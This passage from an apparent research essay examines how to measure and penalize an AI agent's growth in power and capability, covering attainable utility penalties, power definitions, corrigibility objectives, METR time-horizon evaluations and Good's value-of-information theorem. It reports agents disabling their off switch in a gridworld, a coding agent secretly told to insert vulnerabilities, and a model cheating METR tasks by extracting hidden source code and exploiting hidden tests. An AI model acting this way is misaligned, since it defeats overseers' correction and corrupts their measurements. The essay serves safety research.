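where R is a reward function drawn at random. In the safe example, suppose a goal gives "open" and "closed" each a random score between 0 and 1. An agent with the code can always choose the better outcome, which is worth 2/3 on average. An agent without it is nearly always stuck with the closed safe, which is worth a little over 1/2. Reading the code therefore raises its power by about 0.167, again provided that the calculation starts from its beliefs.

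The AUP penalty over the same goals can never be smaller than the change in average attainable utility:

E_R|Q_R(s, a) − Q_R(s, ∅)| ≥ |E_R[Q_R(s, a)] − E_R[Q_R(s, ∅)]|

Power and AUP differ when some goals become easier and others harder. Suppose an agent gives up the code to this safe in exchange for the code to a bank vault, which also has three digits. If the goals are "safe open" and "vault open", attainable utility falls by 0.999 for the first and rises by the same amount for the second. The average stays the same, so power doesn't change. Empowerment doesn't either. AUP gives the exchange a penalty of 0.999. This helps if the designer is worried about vaults, but AUP would penalize the reverse exchange just as heavily.

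In his 2022 thesis, which presents both AUP and the theory of power, Turner says he has no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

### Penalizing the agent's ability to serve its own goal

In 2020 Turner tried to adapt AUP to very capable agents, which led him to look for alternatives to random goals. He first considered survival as the only auxiliary goal, with a reward of 1 whenever the agent is active and 0 otherwise. Survival seemed a good proxy for power, since resources and protection from shutdown both help an agent survive. But a clever enough agent might become much better at its own goal without becoming measurably better at surviving.

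Turner addressed this by using the agent's own reward R as the auxiliary goal. Agents usually seek power in order to do better at R, and the measure registers any increase in their ability to do so. The penalty can only lower the agent's score, so from any state its best possible result on the penalized objective is no higher than its best possible result on R. A designer who limits what the agent can achieve on R therefore also limits what it can achieve on the penalized objective.

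He then made three further changes. He left immediate reward out of the comparison, so that the agent could collect reward freely as long as it didn't improve its prospects of collecting more. He divided by the cost of doing nothing for one step, because the earlier formula became more lenient as the agent grew more powerful. Finally, he penalized only increases, since a modest plan often means passing up opportunities. The result was his equation 5:

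penalty = λ · max(E[V*_R after a] − E[V*_R after ∅], 0) / (V*_R(s) − Q_R(s, ∅))

This formula is much closer to a capability penalty than the original AUP. In the slip and shredder example, with values calculated from beliefs and negligible discounting, reading the code raises the best attainable reward from 0.1 to 100, an increase of 99.9. The agent would lose the same 99.9 by doing nothing, so the fraction is 1 and the penalty is λ. Entering the code then earns 100 without any penalty, because the agent's prospects fall once it has taken the prize. The formula therefore penalizes the agent for acquiring the ability to open the safe, but not for using it.

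Turner checked equation 5 on the Correction level. With random auxiliary goals and a one-step comparison, the agent disabled its off switch at any λ up to 1, and its only substantial penalty was for finishing the level. Under equation 5, it disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or lower, and finishing the level incurred no penalty. This is an improvement, but the level has only about 19 states, and we can't tell from this check whether the agent could do anything useful once λ was high enough to stop it from disabling the switch.

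Critics argued that setting a reward against itself would produce an agent that either maximizes the reward as usual or does nothing, depending on λ. The safe example partly supports them. The agent reads the slip and takes the prize when λ is below 99.9 and guesses blindly when λ is above it, so no value of λ makes it only slightly more capable.

They also argued that an agent's ability to serve its own goal is a poor proxy for its power over people, because people have other goals and the agent can ruin their prospects without improving its own. In one example, an AI earns reward for designing viruses in a laboratory. Equation 5 would penalize it for reading biology textbooks, which make it better at its job, but not for letting a virus escape and cause a pandemic, unless this helped it design more viruses. A penalty based on random auxiliary goals can at least detect that sort of destruction,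 whereas a penalty on the agent's own reward can't avoid side effects even in principle.

Turner replied that he was concerned with superintelligent systems, where he expected power-seeking to be the main danger, and he agreed that his equations did not work as well as he would like. A capability penalty has a narrower aim, so the complaint about side effects matters less. A designer can add a separate penalty for causing pandemics. The textbook example is harder to answer, because for many tasks the designer wants the agent to read textbooks.

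The dispute centered on what it means to pursue a goal without becoming more able to pursue it. Turner gave the example of a factory manager who must make plenty of paperclips this month but may not increase production capacity or upgrade the machines. A critic asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine, make people work longer hours or switch to a steel that causes fewer defects. People understand the instruction because they already have some idea of what counts as capacity, and equation 5 was supposed to supply that idea.

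### The conjecture about self-improvement

Many people worry most about an agent that rewrites its own program to think better. Turner conjectured in 2018 that AUP would penalize generic self-improvement steeply. An improvement is worth making only if it increases what the agent can do during at least one step of its planning period. A general improvement would do this for almost every goal, so the change would appear across the auxiliary set. Some improvements might fade before the end of the plan, so Turner measured the change both immediately and at the end and used the larger figure. He expected the agent to make only the small, task-specific improvements it needed. He noted a possible exception for an improvement that works only while the agent is pursuing its penalized objective.

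He admitted that his reasons were informal and that the set-up did not allow a formal treatment. Attainable utility is what the best possible sequence of actions would achieve, so the formula already assumes perfect planning, and an agent that learns to plan better may not change its attainable utility at all. The experiments provide no evidence for the conjecture either, because the agents in the gridworlds and SafeLife could move about and disturb objects but could not alter their own programs. The conjecture is plausible for an improvement that opens up new actions, such as copying oneself onto more computers, but it has little support for an improvement in skill alone.

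### Beliefs and an adjustable scale

Two recent papers change other parts of the method. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, adapts the penalty to agents that can't observe the whole state:

BeliefAUP = (1/k) · Σ_i |E[u_i(S) under b∅] − E[u_i(S) under b′]|

S is the hidden state, b∅ is the agent's belief about S after doing nothing, b′ is its belief after acting, and each of the k auxiliary functions u_i gives a state a score between 0 and 1. Nayebi makes this impact penalty the fourth of five terms in the agent's objective, after deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working and telling the truth, and before the task. The task reward has an upper bound, and the weights are far enough apart that it can't outweigh the terms above it. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game the agent's best policy is to wait for the human's approval, leave the switch working,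 tell the truth and incur no impact penalty.

The theorem depends on the order of the terms as well as on the penalty. BeliefAUP doesn't reproduce the 0.4995 for the safe, because it averages the scores of hidden states rather than measuring how well the agent could do given what it believes. If u_i is 1 for every state in which some policy would open the safe, it is 1 whatever the code is, so reading the slip doesn't change the average. If u_i is 1 when the code begins with a 4, reading the slip does change the average, but so would learning any other fact on the list, useful or not.

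Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, address the choice of λ. In the safe example, we could work out that λ had to exceed 200 only because we knew both the prize and the penalty. Their method starts with some λ and adjusts it after every action:

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ℓ_t − α)

Here ℓ_t is the harm observed at step t, α is the rate of harm the designer will tolerate, and η is the size of the adjustment. Harm above the target raises λ, and harm below it lowers λ. They prove that the average harm up to step t is at most

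α + [(λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1]/(t + 1)

where λ₀ is the starting value and λ̄ is a value high enough to make the agent always take a designated safe action. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even a hostile one. It assumes that the safe action never causes harm, that every other action incurs some penalty and that somebody can observe the harm afterwards.

One test used real attainable utilities. An agent crossed a grid inhabited by eight species, whose numbers rose and fell with the seasons, and any step onto an occupied square counted as harm. Ordinary AUP, with λ fixed at 0.2, caused harm on 22.5% of steps and earned a total reward of 62. The adjustable version caused harm on 22.9% of steps and earned 70. Its rate of harm also varied much less between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for the fixed version. The fixed version was too cautious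 in winter, when there was little to harm, and in one comparison it stood still for 33 consecutive steps.

The other tests replaced attainable utilities with scores from weaker language models acting as overseers. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a text game from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark of ethical choices, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a penalty had a violation rate of 21.5% and a reward of 54.0. With a 10% target, the rate fell to 10.9% and the reward to 49.0. In a second game, the same target reduced the violation rate from 30.0% to 8.2% but lowered the reward by about a quarter. The method also stayed close to its targets in a test with a coding agent that sometimes had secret instructions to insert vulnerabilities.

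These results are encouraging for harms that people can see and count. But to calibrate a capability penalty this way, someone would have to notice after each step whether the agent had become more capable, which is the same measurement problem. A guarantee about averages is also less reassuring when a single large gain could put the agent beyond control, and Overman and Bayati say their method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

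## Acquired skills, which optimal-value measures miss

Turner's conjecture about self-improvement ran into trouble because attainable utility already assumes perfect planning. The same problem affects every measure based on optimal value, and it affects ordinary practice as much as self-modification. The definition of optimal value shows why:

V*(s) = max over π of V^π(s)

V* is the maximum value over all policies, including the one the agent will follow after it has practised. Practice moves the agent to a better policy in this set, which raises V^π, but the set and its best member stay the same, so V* doesn't change. An agent can therefore become more capable by gaining options or information, which raises V*, or by making better use of what it has, which narrows the gap between V^π and V*. A penalty on V* applies only to gains in options and information.

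### A dial that clicks

Suppose the safe's dial clicks faintly as the agent turns it, and a trained listener can use the clicks to narrow the thousand codes to ten. The agent can learn this skill by practising on other safes. It still has one attempt, so the skill raises its chance of success from 0.001 to 0.1 and its expected prize from 0.1 to 10. The table compares learning this skill with reading the slip of paper when the dial is silent. Each cell gives the expected prize before and after.

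| Measure | Reading the slip | Practising on the dial |
|---|---|---|
| V*, treating the code as known | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| V*, from the agent's beliefs | 0.1 → 100 | 10 → 10 |
| V^π | 0.1 → 100 | 0.1 → 10 |

As with the earlier measures, V* registers reading the slip only if it starts from the agent's beliefs. Even then, it doesn't register practice. A perfect reasoner who knew how the lock worked would identify the ten candidates from the clicks on its first try, so V* is already 10 while the real agent still can't tell one click from another.

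This assumes that the agent's beliefs already include how the clicks depend on the code. If the agent doesn't know whether a loud click marks a right digit or a wrong one, it also learns a fact about locks from the practice safes, and V* can rise. So part of what we ordinarily call skill counts as knowledge, depending on what the designer writes into the belief state.

V^π needs some care too. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a function from everything that has happened so far to probabilities over its next action. On that definition, a learning algorithm is one fixed policy that covers both its clumsy early attempts and its later expert ones, so practice doesn't change the policy. To detect the effect of practice, a designer has to compare V^π for the agent in front of the same safe after two histories, one with practice and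 one without.

An expert safe-cracker that walks past safes has a V^π of zero for opening them, so a measure of skill has to estimate how well the agent would do at a goal if it had that goal, using its actual abilities.

### Power for imperfect agents

In an appendix to his thesis, Turner adapts his definition of power to answer this question. He observes that some policy would have you pick the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. He therefore introduces a function, pol, that takes a goal and returns, informally, the best policy the agent knows for it. Power is then the average result of using those policies:

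POWER^pol(s) = E[(1 − γ) · V_R^pol(R)(s′)]

Here R is a randomly drawn goal, s′ is the state the agent reaches after one step of pol(R), and the factor 1 − γ keeps the total on the same scale as a single reward.

His example is a world with a huge number of actions. The agent first goes left or right. On the left, half the actions lead to final state 1 and half to final state 2. On the right, one action leads to state 3, another leads to state 4, and the rest lead to state 5. An agent that explores at random soon finds states 1, 2 and 5 but almost certainly never finds 3 or 4.

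Suppose there are five final states, and each goal gives every state a random score between 0 and 1. An agent that acts at random averages 0.5. Once it knows how to reach three of the states, it can choose the best of them and averages 0.75. If it knew how to reach all five, it would average about 0.83. Optimal POWER is about 0.83 throughout, even as the agent learns.

Optimal POWER can also give the wrong direction for gaining power. It is 0.75 on the right, for the best of three states, and 0.67 on the left, for the best of two. But an agent that knows only state 5 on the right can expect just 0.5 there. A penalty on optimal POWER would therefore be larger when this agent goes right, even though it can do less there.

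If the scores for "open" and "closed" are random, an agent that can open the safe with probability p has a POWER^pol of 1/2 + p/6. Learning to interpret the clicks raises this by 0.0165, about a tenth of the gain from reading the code, so the measure registers both.

Finding pol is difficult. Researchers can give a planner another goal and see what it does, but a network trained for a single task may have no way to accept another goal. Telling a language model to pursue a goal shows only what it does when told in that way. Averaging over goals can also hide that an agent has lost one skill while gaining another, as it did with the codes to the safe and the bank vault.

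Heitzig and Potham put more of the agent's limitations into the formula. They designed it for a robot that tries to increase people's power, so they needed to estimate what people can achieve in practice:

W = log₂ Σ_g V(g)^ζ

V(g) is the probability that the person would actually bring about goal g. The robot assumes that people act partly from habit and otherwise choose each action with probability proportional to exp(β × the action's estimated value). Here β measures rationality, not the size of a penalty. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows their choices approach perfection. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so a reliable way of reaching one goal counts for more than unreliable ways of reaching several.

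Under this measure, extra options can reduce power. Suppose someone has k options, each of which achieves a different goal. If we ignore habit, they pick the one they want with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), and their power is greatest when k is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). With β = 3 and ζ = 2, power peaks at 19 options, which gives 2.4 bits. With 1,000 options, power falls to −1.4 bits because the person usually picks the wrong one, while empowerment rises from 4.2 bits to 10.

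We can describe the agent's practice on the dial as a rise in β. An agent choosing among a thousand codes succeeds with probability 0.001 when β is 0 and with probability 0.1 when β is about 4.7. This reproduces the success rate but not the skill, because the formula spreads the agent's mistakes over all 999 wrong codes, whereas an agent with a trained ear would confine them to nine.

The extra weight on reliability also causes a problem when the measure is used as a penalty. If the goals are "open" and "closed" and ζ is 2, learning to interpret the clicks adds log₂(1 + 0.1²), or 0.014 bits, while learning to open the safe every time would add 1 bit. The agent could improve its chances of opening the safe a hundredfold while incurring about a seventieth of the penalty for learning to open it every time.

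Calculating W requires a model of the world, a set of goals, and estimates of the person's habits, rationality and beliefs about other people. Heitzig and Potham warn that inaccurate estimates could lead the robot to overestimate what people can do. They add that a robot that does research and shares its findings may gain more power than the humans it helps, because it can understand findings that they can't.

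### General intelligence and speed of learning

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a much broader test of the agent's actual policy:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V_μ^π

The sum covers every computable environment μ in which total reward is at most 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, so simple environments count for more. Nobody can calculate K exactly, and a designer would have to use a sample of environments.

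Even an exact score would be a poor measure of any one skill. If an environment with combination safes takes 30 more bits to describe than a simpler one, it gets about a billionth of the simpler one's weight. Most skills that worry people belong to complicated environments, so an agent could learn to break into computers with almost no effect on its score. The score also counts in advance anything the agent will learn within an environment, because π includes its way of learning. As with V^π, the designer can detect the effect of practice only by restarting the test with an agent that keeps what it has learned.

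In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued against measuring intelligence by skill, because a developer can give a system skill through enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skill. Roughly, a system scores well if it reaches a high level on tasks very different from what it has seen, with little built-in knowledge and little experience. Suppose one agent learns to interpret the clicks from ten practice safes and another needs ten thousand. Their V^π is the same afterwards, but Chollet would rate the first much higher.

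A penalty on this quantity wouldn't discourage either agent from practising unless practice also made it a faster learner. That might suit a designer who is mainly worried about an agent rewriting its own learning algorithm. The penalty wouldn't stop an agent from slowly accumulating dangerous skills. The designer would also need a way to measure how much the agent knew at the start.

### Counting behaviours and measuring plasticity

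A designer could instead count the different things an agent has learned to do. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor et al., 2016) and *Diversity Is All You Need* (Eysenbach et al., 2018) train agents to behave differently depending on a label, so that an observer can work out the label from the states that follow. The mutual information between the label and the states then indicates how many distinct behaviors the agent has learned.

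This measure, unlike optimal empowerment, counts only behaviours the agent has learned. But it counts eight ways of tapping on the safe as eight behaviours, and learning to open the safe adds only one more. If all nine are equally likely, the gain is log₂ 9 − log₂ 8, or 0.17 bits. The designer also has to decide which differences between states matter, as with reachability.

Abel and colleagues measure something closer to learning itself. They define plasticity as the amount of influence that an agent's observations have on its actions:

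P(agent) = max over environments of I(O → A)

The arrow stands for directed information, which adds up, over a chosen period, how much the observations so far reveal about each next action beyond what the earlier actions already reveal. An agent that ignores its observations has a plasticity of zero.

Suppose the slip holds a random three-digit code and the agent enters whatever it reads. Its plasticity over those two steps is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. An agent that instead enters a random three-digit number from a raffle ticket has the same plasticity, although it is no more likely to open the safe than if it had guessed. Plasticity measures how much experience has affected the agent, not whether the effect was useful.

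Plasticity can also be zero when an agent learns something valuable. If the environment is deterministic, the agent could not have observed anything else, so by this definition its observations carry no information into its actions. Abel and colleagues admit that this may seem puzzling and suggest replacing actions with the agent's internal state, since an agent with limited memory may find even a deterministic environment unpredictable. Their other suggestion, measuring how much observations affect which policy the agent adopts, is more useful for detecting practice. An expert that reacts to every click but has stopped learning would have high plasticity in its actions and none in its choice of policy. This measure could still count losing a skill as much as gaining one.

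Plasticity and empowerment also provably limit each other. Over the same period, their sum can't exceed the smaller of two quantities, which depend on the length of the period and the numbers of possible observations and actions. One example is a mouse in a row of rooms with lights. In the room at one end, the light changes at random and the mouse can only watch, while at the other end the mouse controls the light completely. An agent can get around the limit by alternating between the two, for instance by listening to the dial first and entering a code afterwards. A designer who measured only the agent's control over the world would find little while it was listening.

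### Measuring skill in real systems

Researchers do measure the skills of AI systems, usually by giving them tasks. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems reports the length of task that each system can complete. The evaluators first pay human experts to do most of the tasks and record how long they take. They then run the system six times on each task and fit a curve:

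P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a human needs, k sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. The time horizon measures what a system does with the abilities it has, so it is much closer to V^π than to V*.

Two systems could have the same horizon and succeed at quite different tasks, so the horizon doesn't show which skills a system has. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always completed about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

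A more serious problem arises when a system cheats. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such runs.

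| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none reported |

METR normally counts cheating as failure but didn't regard any of these estimates as robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of at least 24, or more than four and a half doublings. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the historical rate as one doubling every four months, so the choice of scoring rule can change the estimate by the equivalent of about a year and a half of progress.

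A capability penalty can't settle this by adopting METR's usual rule. If an agent opens a practice safe by unscrewing the back, it has failed a test of whether it can interpret clicks but passed a test of whether it can get into safes. Extracting hidden source code is also a capability, which a designer might particularly want to restrain. Counting it as failure leaves that capability out, while counting it as success credits the model with weeks of software work that it didn't do. I expect a designer would need separate measures for extracting the code and for doing the software work.

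Time horizons also measure capability unevenly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks become only slightly harder for AI as the time a human needs rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises more steadily. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A penalty on the logarithm of the horizon would be the same for both.

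The choice of tasks also matters, though how much depends on the change. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models with a new set of tasks in January, most of the new figures fell within the earlier confidence intervals. But both sets consisted mainly of software tasks that a computer could score. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. METR had added much longer tasks and some that required judgement. According to Newsroom America, models designed new AI evaluations in one of these tasks, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the evaluations useful.

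Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing from data released by OpenAI and Google that AI systems can handle only much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is growing. METR itself describes its tasks as cleaner than most real work and reports that AI agents do worse on messier ones. This supports Naam's claim that there is a gap, but his evidence that it is growing covers a short period, with the OpenAI comparison running only from June to October.

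Even a perfect set of tasks would be hard to use inside an objective. A METR evaluation involves about 1,000 runs and usually takes at least one or two weeks, partly because people have to review suspected cheating. That is too slow for an agent that needs a penalty for its next action, though a developer could wait that long before releasing a model.

### Skills stored as files

Some agents keep part of what they have learned in files, which makes it easier to inspect. Voyager, a Minecraft-playing agent that Guanzhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, writes programs for things it learns to do and saves them in a library for later use. Agent Skills, which Anthropic introduced in October 2025, are folders of instructions, scripts and other material that its Claude models can load when a task requires them.

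A designer can count such files, but a single file may contain a hundred procedures or none that work. It is more informative to remove a file and test the agent again:

value of a file = V^π with the file − V^π without it

If deleting the agent's own notes on how to interpret the clicks lowers its chance of opening the safe from 0.1 to 0.001, the notes are worth 9.9. This measures the contribution of one acquired skill directly and doesn't require knowing the best possible policy.

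The test can still go wrong when files overlap. If the agent has two copies of the notes, deleting either one makes no difference, so both appear worthless. The test also misses skills that training has stored in a network's weights, because they aren't in the library. A file's value also depends on the model that uses it. Notes that are useless to a model that can't follow them may be worth 9.9 to its successor, so a designer who replaces the model has to retest the whole library, even if nobody has added a file.

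## Good's theorem: why free information is worth having, and when it is not

Learning a fact, unlike practising a skill, can raise V* when V* is calculated from the agent's beliefs. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that covers every such case. If an agent maximizes expected utility, making a free observation before choosing is on average at least as good as choosing at once, and it is better if some possible result would change the choice.

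Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, say that for an observation to be free, the agent must not give up any money, time or opportunity to make it, and it must not affect anything on which the success of the agent's acts depends. The theorem also assumes that the agent updates by conditioning. After the agent learns e, its probability for a state s becomes P(s | e), which is its prior probability for s and e together divided by its prior probability for e.

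### The proof

Let u(a, s) be the utility of act a in state s. An agent that chooses now can expect

N = max over a of Σ_s P(s) · u(a, s)

Suppose it can first learn which of several mutually exclusive results e is true. It will then pick the best act for that result, so before looking it can expect

L = Σ_e P(e) · max over a of Σ_s P(s | e) · u(a, s)

P(e) times P(s | e) is P(s, e), the probability of both together, and adding P(s, e) over every result gives back P(s). If we write g(a, e) for Σ_s P(s, e) · u(a, s), the two quantities become

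N = max over a of Σ_e g(a, e)

L = Σ_e max over a of g(a, e)

Let a* be the best act to choose now. For each result e, the best act for that result scores at least as well as a*, so max over a of g(a, e) ≥ g(a*, e). Summing over all results gives L ≥ N, with equality only if a single act is best after every possible result. The difference, L − N, is the value of information.

Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, picture the choice as a table with a row for each act and a column for each possible result of looking. An agent that chooses now must pick one row and receives its average. An agent that looks first can pick the best cell in each column, and the average of those cells is never less than the highest row average.

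In the safe example, a result that leaves m codes possible has probability m/1,000, and the agent's guess is then right with probability 1/m. The m cancels, so each possible result adds 0.1 to the expected prize.

| What the agent learns first | Possible answers | Expected prize | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Whether the code is 417 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Whether the code is even | 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
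| The first digit | 10 | 1 | 0.9 |
| The whole code | 1,000 | 100 | 99.9 |

Learning whether the code is even provides far more bits than learning whether it is 417, but is worth no more. This is a problem for a penalty proportional to the number of bits.

The theorem is about averages. An agent can still end up worse off for looking, for instance if a usually reliable slip is out of date and leads it to abandon a correct guess.

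### Who proved it

Good was answering a difficulty that the philosopher A. J. Ayer raised in 1957 for the view that probability is a logical relation between a statement and some evidence. On that view, a horse's chance of winning given only its jockey's name is just as correct as its chance given everything we know about the race. Ayer asked why anyone should then prefer to bet on the second figure. Good replied that a person who uses more of the evidence can expect to do better.

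*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea through several earlier versions. Leonard Savage proved one in 1954, in the book whose decision theory Good used. Frank Ramsey had sketched another in a note that stayed unpublished for decades. Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician who spent a year in Cambridge around the time of Ramsey's death, published hers in 1931.

Hosiasson compared two people who face the same long series of bets, where one knows more about each case than the other. Torsell illustrates this with a bag of coins in which red ones land heads 80% of the time and blue ones 30%. If 40 coins in every 100 are red, a coin drawn at random lands heads half the time, so a bettor who can't see the colours wins about 50 even bets in 100. A bettor who can see them bets on heads for red and tails for blue, and wins about 32 + 42 = 74.

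In her first argument, Hosiasson assumed that the probabilities matched the actual frequencies, so the better-informed bettor was certain to win at least as much. She wasn't satisfied with that assumption, so her second argument mostly does without it and compares expected winnings instead. This second argument rests on the same inequality as Good's, but it covers only a series of bets, whereas Good's covers any decision.

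### What a penalty has to outweigh

The theorem implies that free observation never lowers the average V* calculated from the agent's beliefs. So an agent with a task always has a reason to learn anything that might change what it does. Gallow's point about what an agent must give up to acquire useful things has less force here, since a software agent can look up a great deal while giving up almost nothing.

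A capability penalty therefore has to outweigh the value of information each time, and that value depends on what the agent already knows and how much is at stake. Suppose the three digits of the code are on three separate slips. The last digit is worth 0.9 to an agent that knows neither of the others and 90 to an agent that knows both. A penalty of 5 per slip would stop an agent that considers one slip at a time, because the first isn't worth 5. An agent that plans ahead would read all three, since 100 − 15 is much more than the 0.1 it can expect from guessing. To stop that agent, the penalty has to be more than 33.3 per slip. If the next safe holds 10,000, the value of each digit and the penalty needed both go up a hundredfold.

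Information can also be worth nothing. An agent that has no attempts left and can't get more has no use for the code, because learning it would not change what the agent does. Restricting what an agent can do with a fact removes its reason to learn it, even without a penalty on learning.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, imagines an agent that is always offered more free information and can always delay its decision a little longer. If it applies the theorem each time and accepts the offer, it never acts. The theorem compares choosing now with choosing after getting the information, so it doesn't support a plan that never reaches the choice.

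### Evidence that falls short of certainty

Good's agent learns a proposition for certain. Real observation is often murkier. In dim light, an agent might become 70% confident that the code ends in 7 and 30% confident that it ends in 1, with no statement in its vocabulary that describes exactly what it saw. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for this:

new P(q) = Σ_i P(q | e_i) · new P(e_i)

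The glance directly changes the agent's confidence in each e_i, here the possible last digits, and its other beliefs change as a result. Graves (1989) showed in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* that Good's result still holds for an agent that updates this way. If the agent expects every glance to leave it with a 70/30 split like this one, its best guess will be right with probability 0.7/100, so the glance is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6.

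Skyrms removed even more of the structure. He asked only that the agent regard the coming change in its beliefs as learning, which he expressed as condition M:

P(q | my later probabilities will be p*) = p*(q)

In other words, if the agent supposes that it will end up 70% confident of something, it is 70% confident of it now, on that supposition. It follows that its present probabilities are the average of the ones it might have later. The expected utility of its best act is a convex function of its probabilities, because it is the highest of several straight lines, one for each act. For any convex function, the average of its values is at least its value at the average (this is Jensen's inequality), so

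E[V*(later beliefs)] ≥ V*(present beliefs)

The new beliefs in this argument could come from thinking as well as from observing, so an agent has a similar reason to think further before it acts, at least when thinking takes no time or other resources.

Condition M also identifies changes of belief that an agent ought to avoid. Ulysses expects that after hearing the sirens he will think the rocks harmless. Even supposing that he will come to think so, he now believes they are dangerous. So he doesn't regard the song as a source of information about the rocks, and he has himself tied up.

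### When looking changes the situation

Skyrms illustrates one exception with an Abbott and Costello film. Costello has to keep a match dry until the crucial moment. He says he is sure it is dry because he lit it a little while ago, but lighting it also made it useless.

Looking can also change what other people do. Suppose the owner of the safe has a camera on the drawer and will empty the safe if he sees the agent reading the slip. If he notices with probability q, reading is worth 100 · (1 − q). A blind guess is worth 0.1, so the agent does better by not reading only when q is above 0.999.

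Looking can cause trouble even if nothing changes afterwards, provided that somebody predicted whether the agent would look. In *Rain*, a case in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a reliable predictor put $1 in a black box if she expected the agent to look out of the window to check for rain, and $2 in a white box if she expected it not to. The agent thinks the two predictions equally likely. If it doesn't look, it takes the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If it does look, it becomes confident that she predicted this, and takes the black box. By its estimate before looking, that box is worth only 50 cents. The weather is irrelevant to the boxes, but by looking the agent also learns that it is the kind of agent that looks, and this misleads it about what they contain.

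The choice of decision theory matters in such cases. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what the act would cause. Evidential decision theory evaluates it by what the agent should expect if it learned that it had performed the act. The two theories recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem, where an agent may take an opaque box alone or take it together with a visible $1,000. A good predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box. An evidential decision theorist takes only the opaque box, because doing so is evidence that the million is there.

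Now suppose the agent can look inside the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor has allowed for this. Whatever it sees, the agent will then take both boxes, because it knows the contents. Taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty, so an evidential decision theorist refuses to look. Skyrms concluded that Good's theorem fails for evidential decision theory but holds generally for causal decision theory. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* disputes the claim about causal decision theory, because the agent in *Rain* follows that theory. The box example still shows that one can't apply the theorem without checking what else the agent would learn from the act of looking.

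### Imprecise probabilities

Some philosophers think that an agent with little evidence should hold a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. Bradley and Steele show how this can make information unwelcome. In their example, two urns hold ten marbles each, ten black and ten white in total, and the agent has no idea how the colors are divided between the urns. A fair coin decides which urn a marble will be drawn from. A bet on black wins 3 or loses 1.

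Before learning how the coin landed, the agent gives black a probability of exactly 0.5, because the proportions of black marbles in the two urns add up to 1. The bet therefore has an expected value of 1. Once the agent learns which urn the marble comes from, its probability for black widens to the whole range from 0 to 1, and the bet's expected value ranges from −1 to 3. This widening is called dilation, and it happens whichever urn the marble comes from.

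Suppose the agent follows gamma-maximin, a rule that ranks each option by the lowest expected utility in its range. After learning which urn the coin picked, it will refuse the bet and get 0. It can foresee this, so it would give up anything up to 1 to avoid finding out. *When Ignorance Is Bliss* similarly argues that an agent that represents its uncertainty with a set of probability measures is sometimes better off ignoring even relevant information.

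Bradley and Steele regard paying to avoid free evidence as irrational and blame the decision rule. They prefer a more permissive rule, which allows any option unless another does better under every probability in the set. An agent that follows this rule may avoid free evidence but never has to.

### Risk-averse preferences

In expected utility theory, the spread of possible results matters only through their utilities. Several rival theories let an agent care about the spread directly, and Ahmed and Salow use a version of the Allais paradox to show that such an agent can have reason to decline free information.

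In one of their choices, a lottery draws a number from 1 to 100. The agent can have a million dollars whatever happens, or take a gamble:

| | Number is 1 | Number is 2 to 11 | Number is 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure thing | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |

In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, a gamble's value is the utility of its worst result plus each possible step up in utility, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose the function squares the probability, and the agent assigns utilities of 0, 1 and 2 to nothing, one million and five million. The gamble is worth 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901, so the agent prefers the sure million, which is worth 1.

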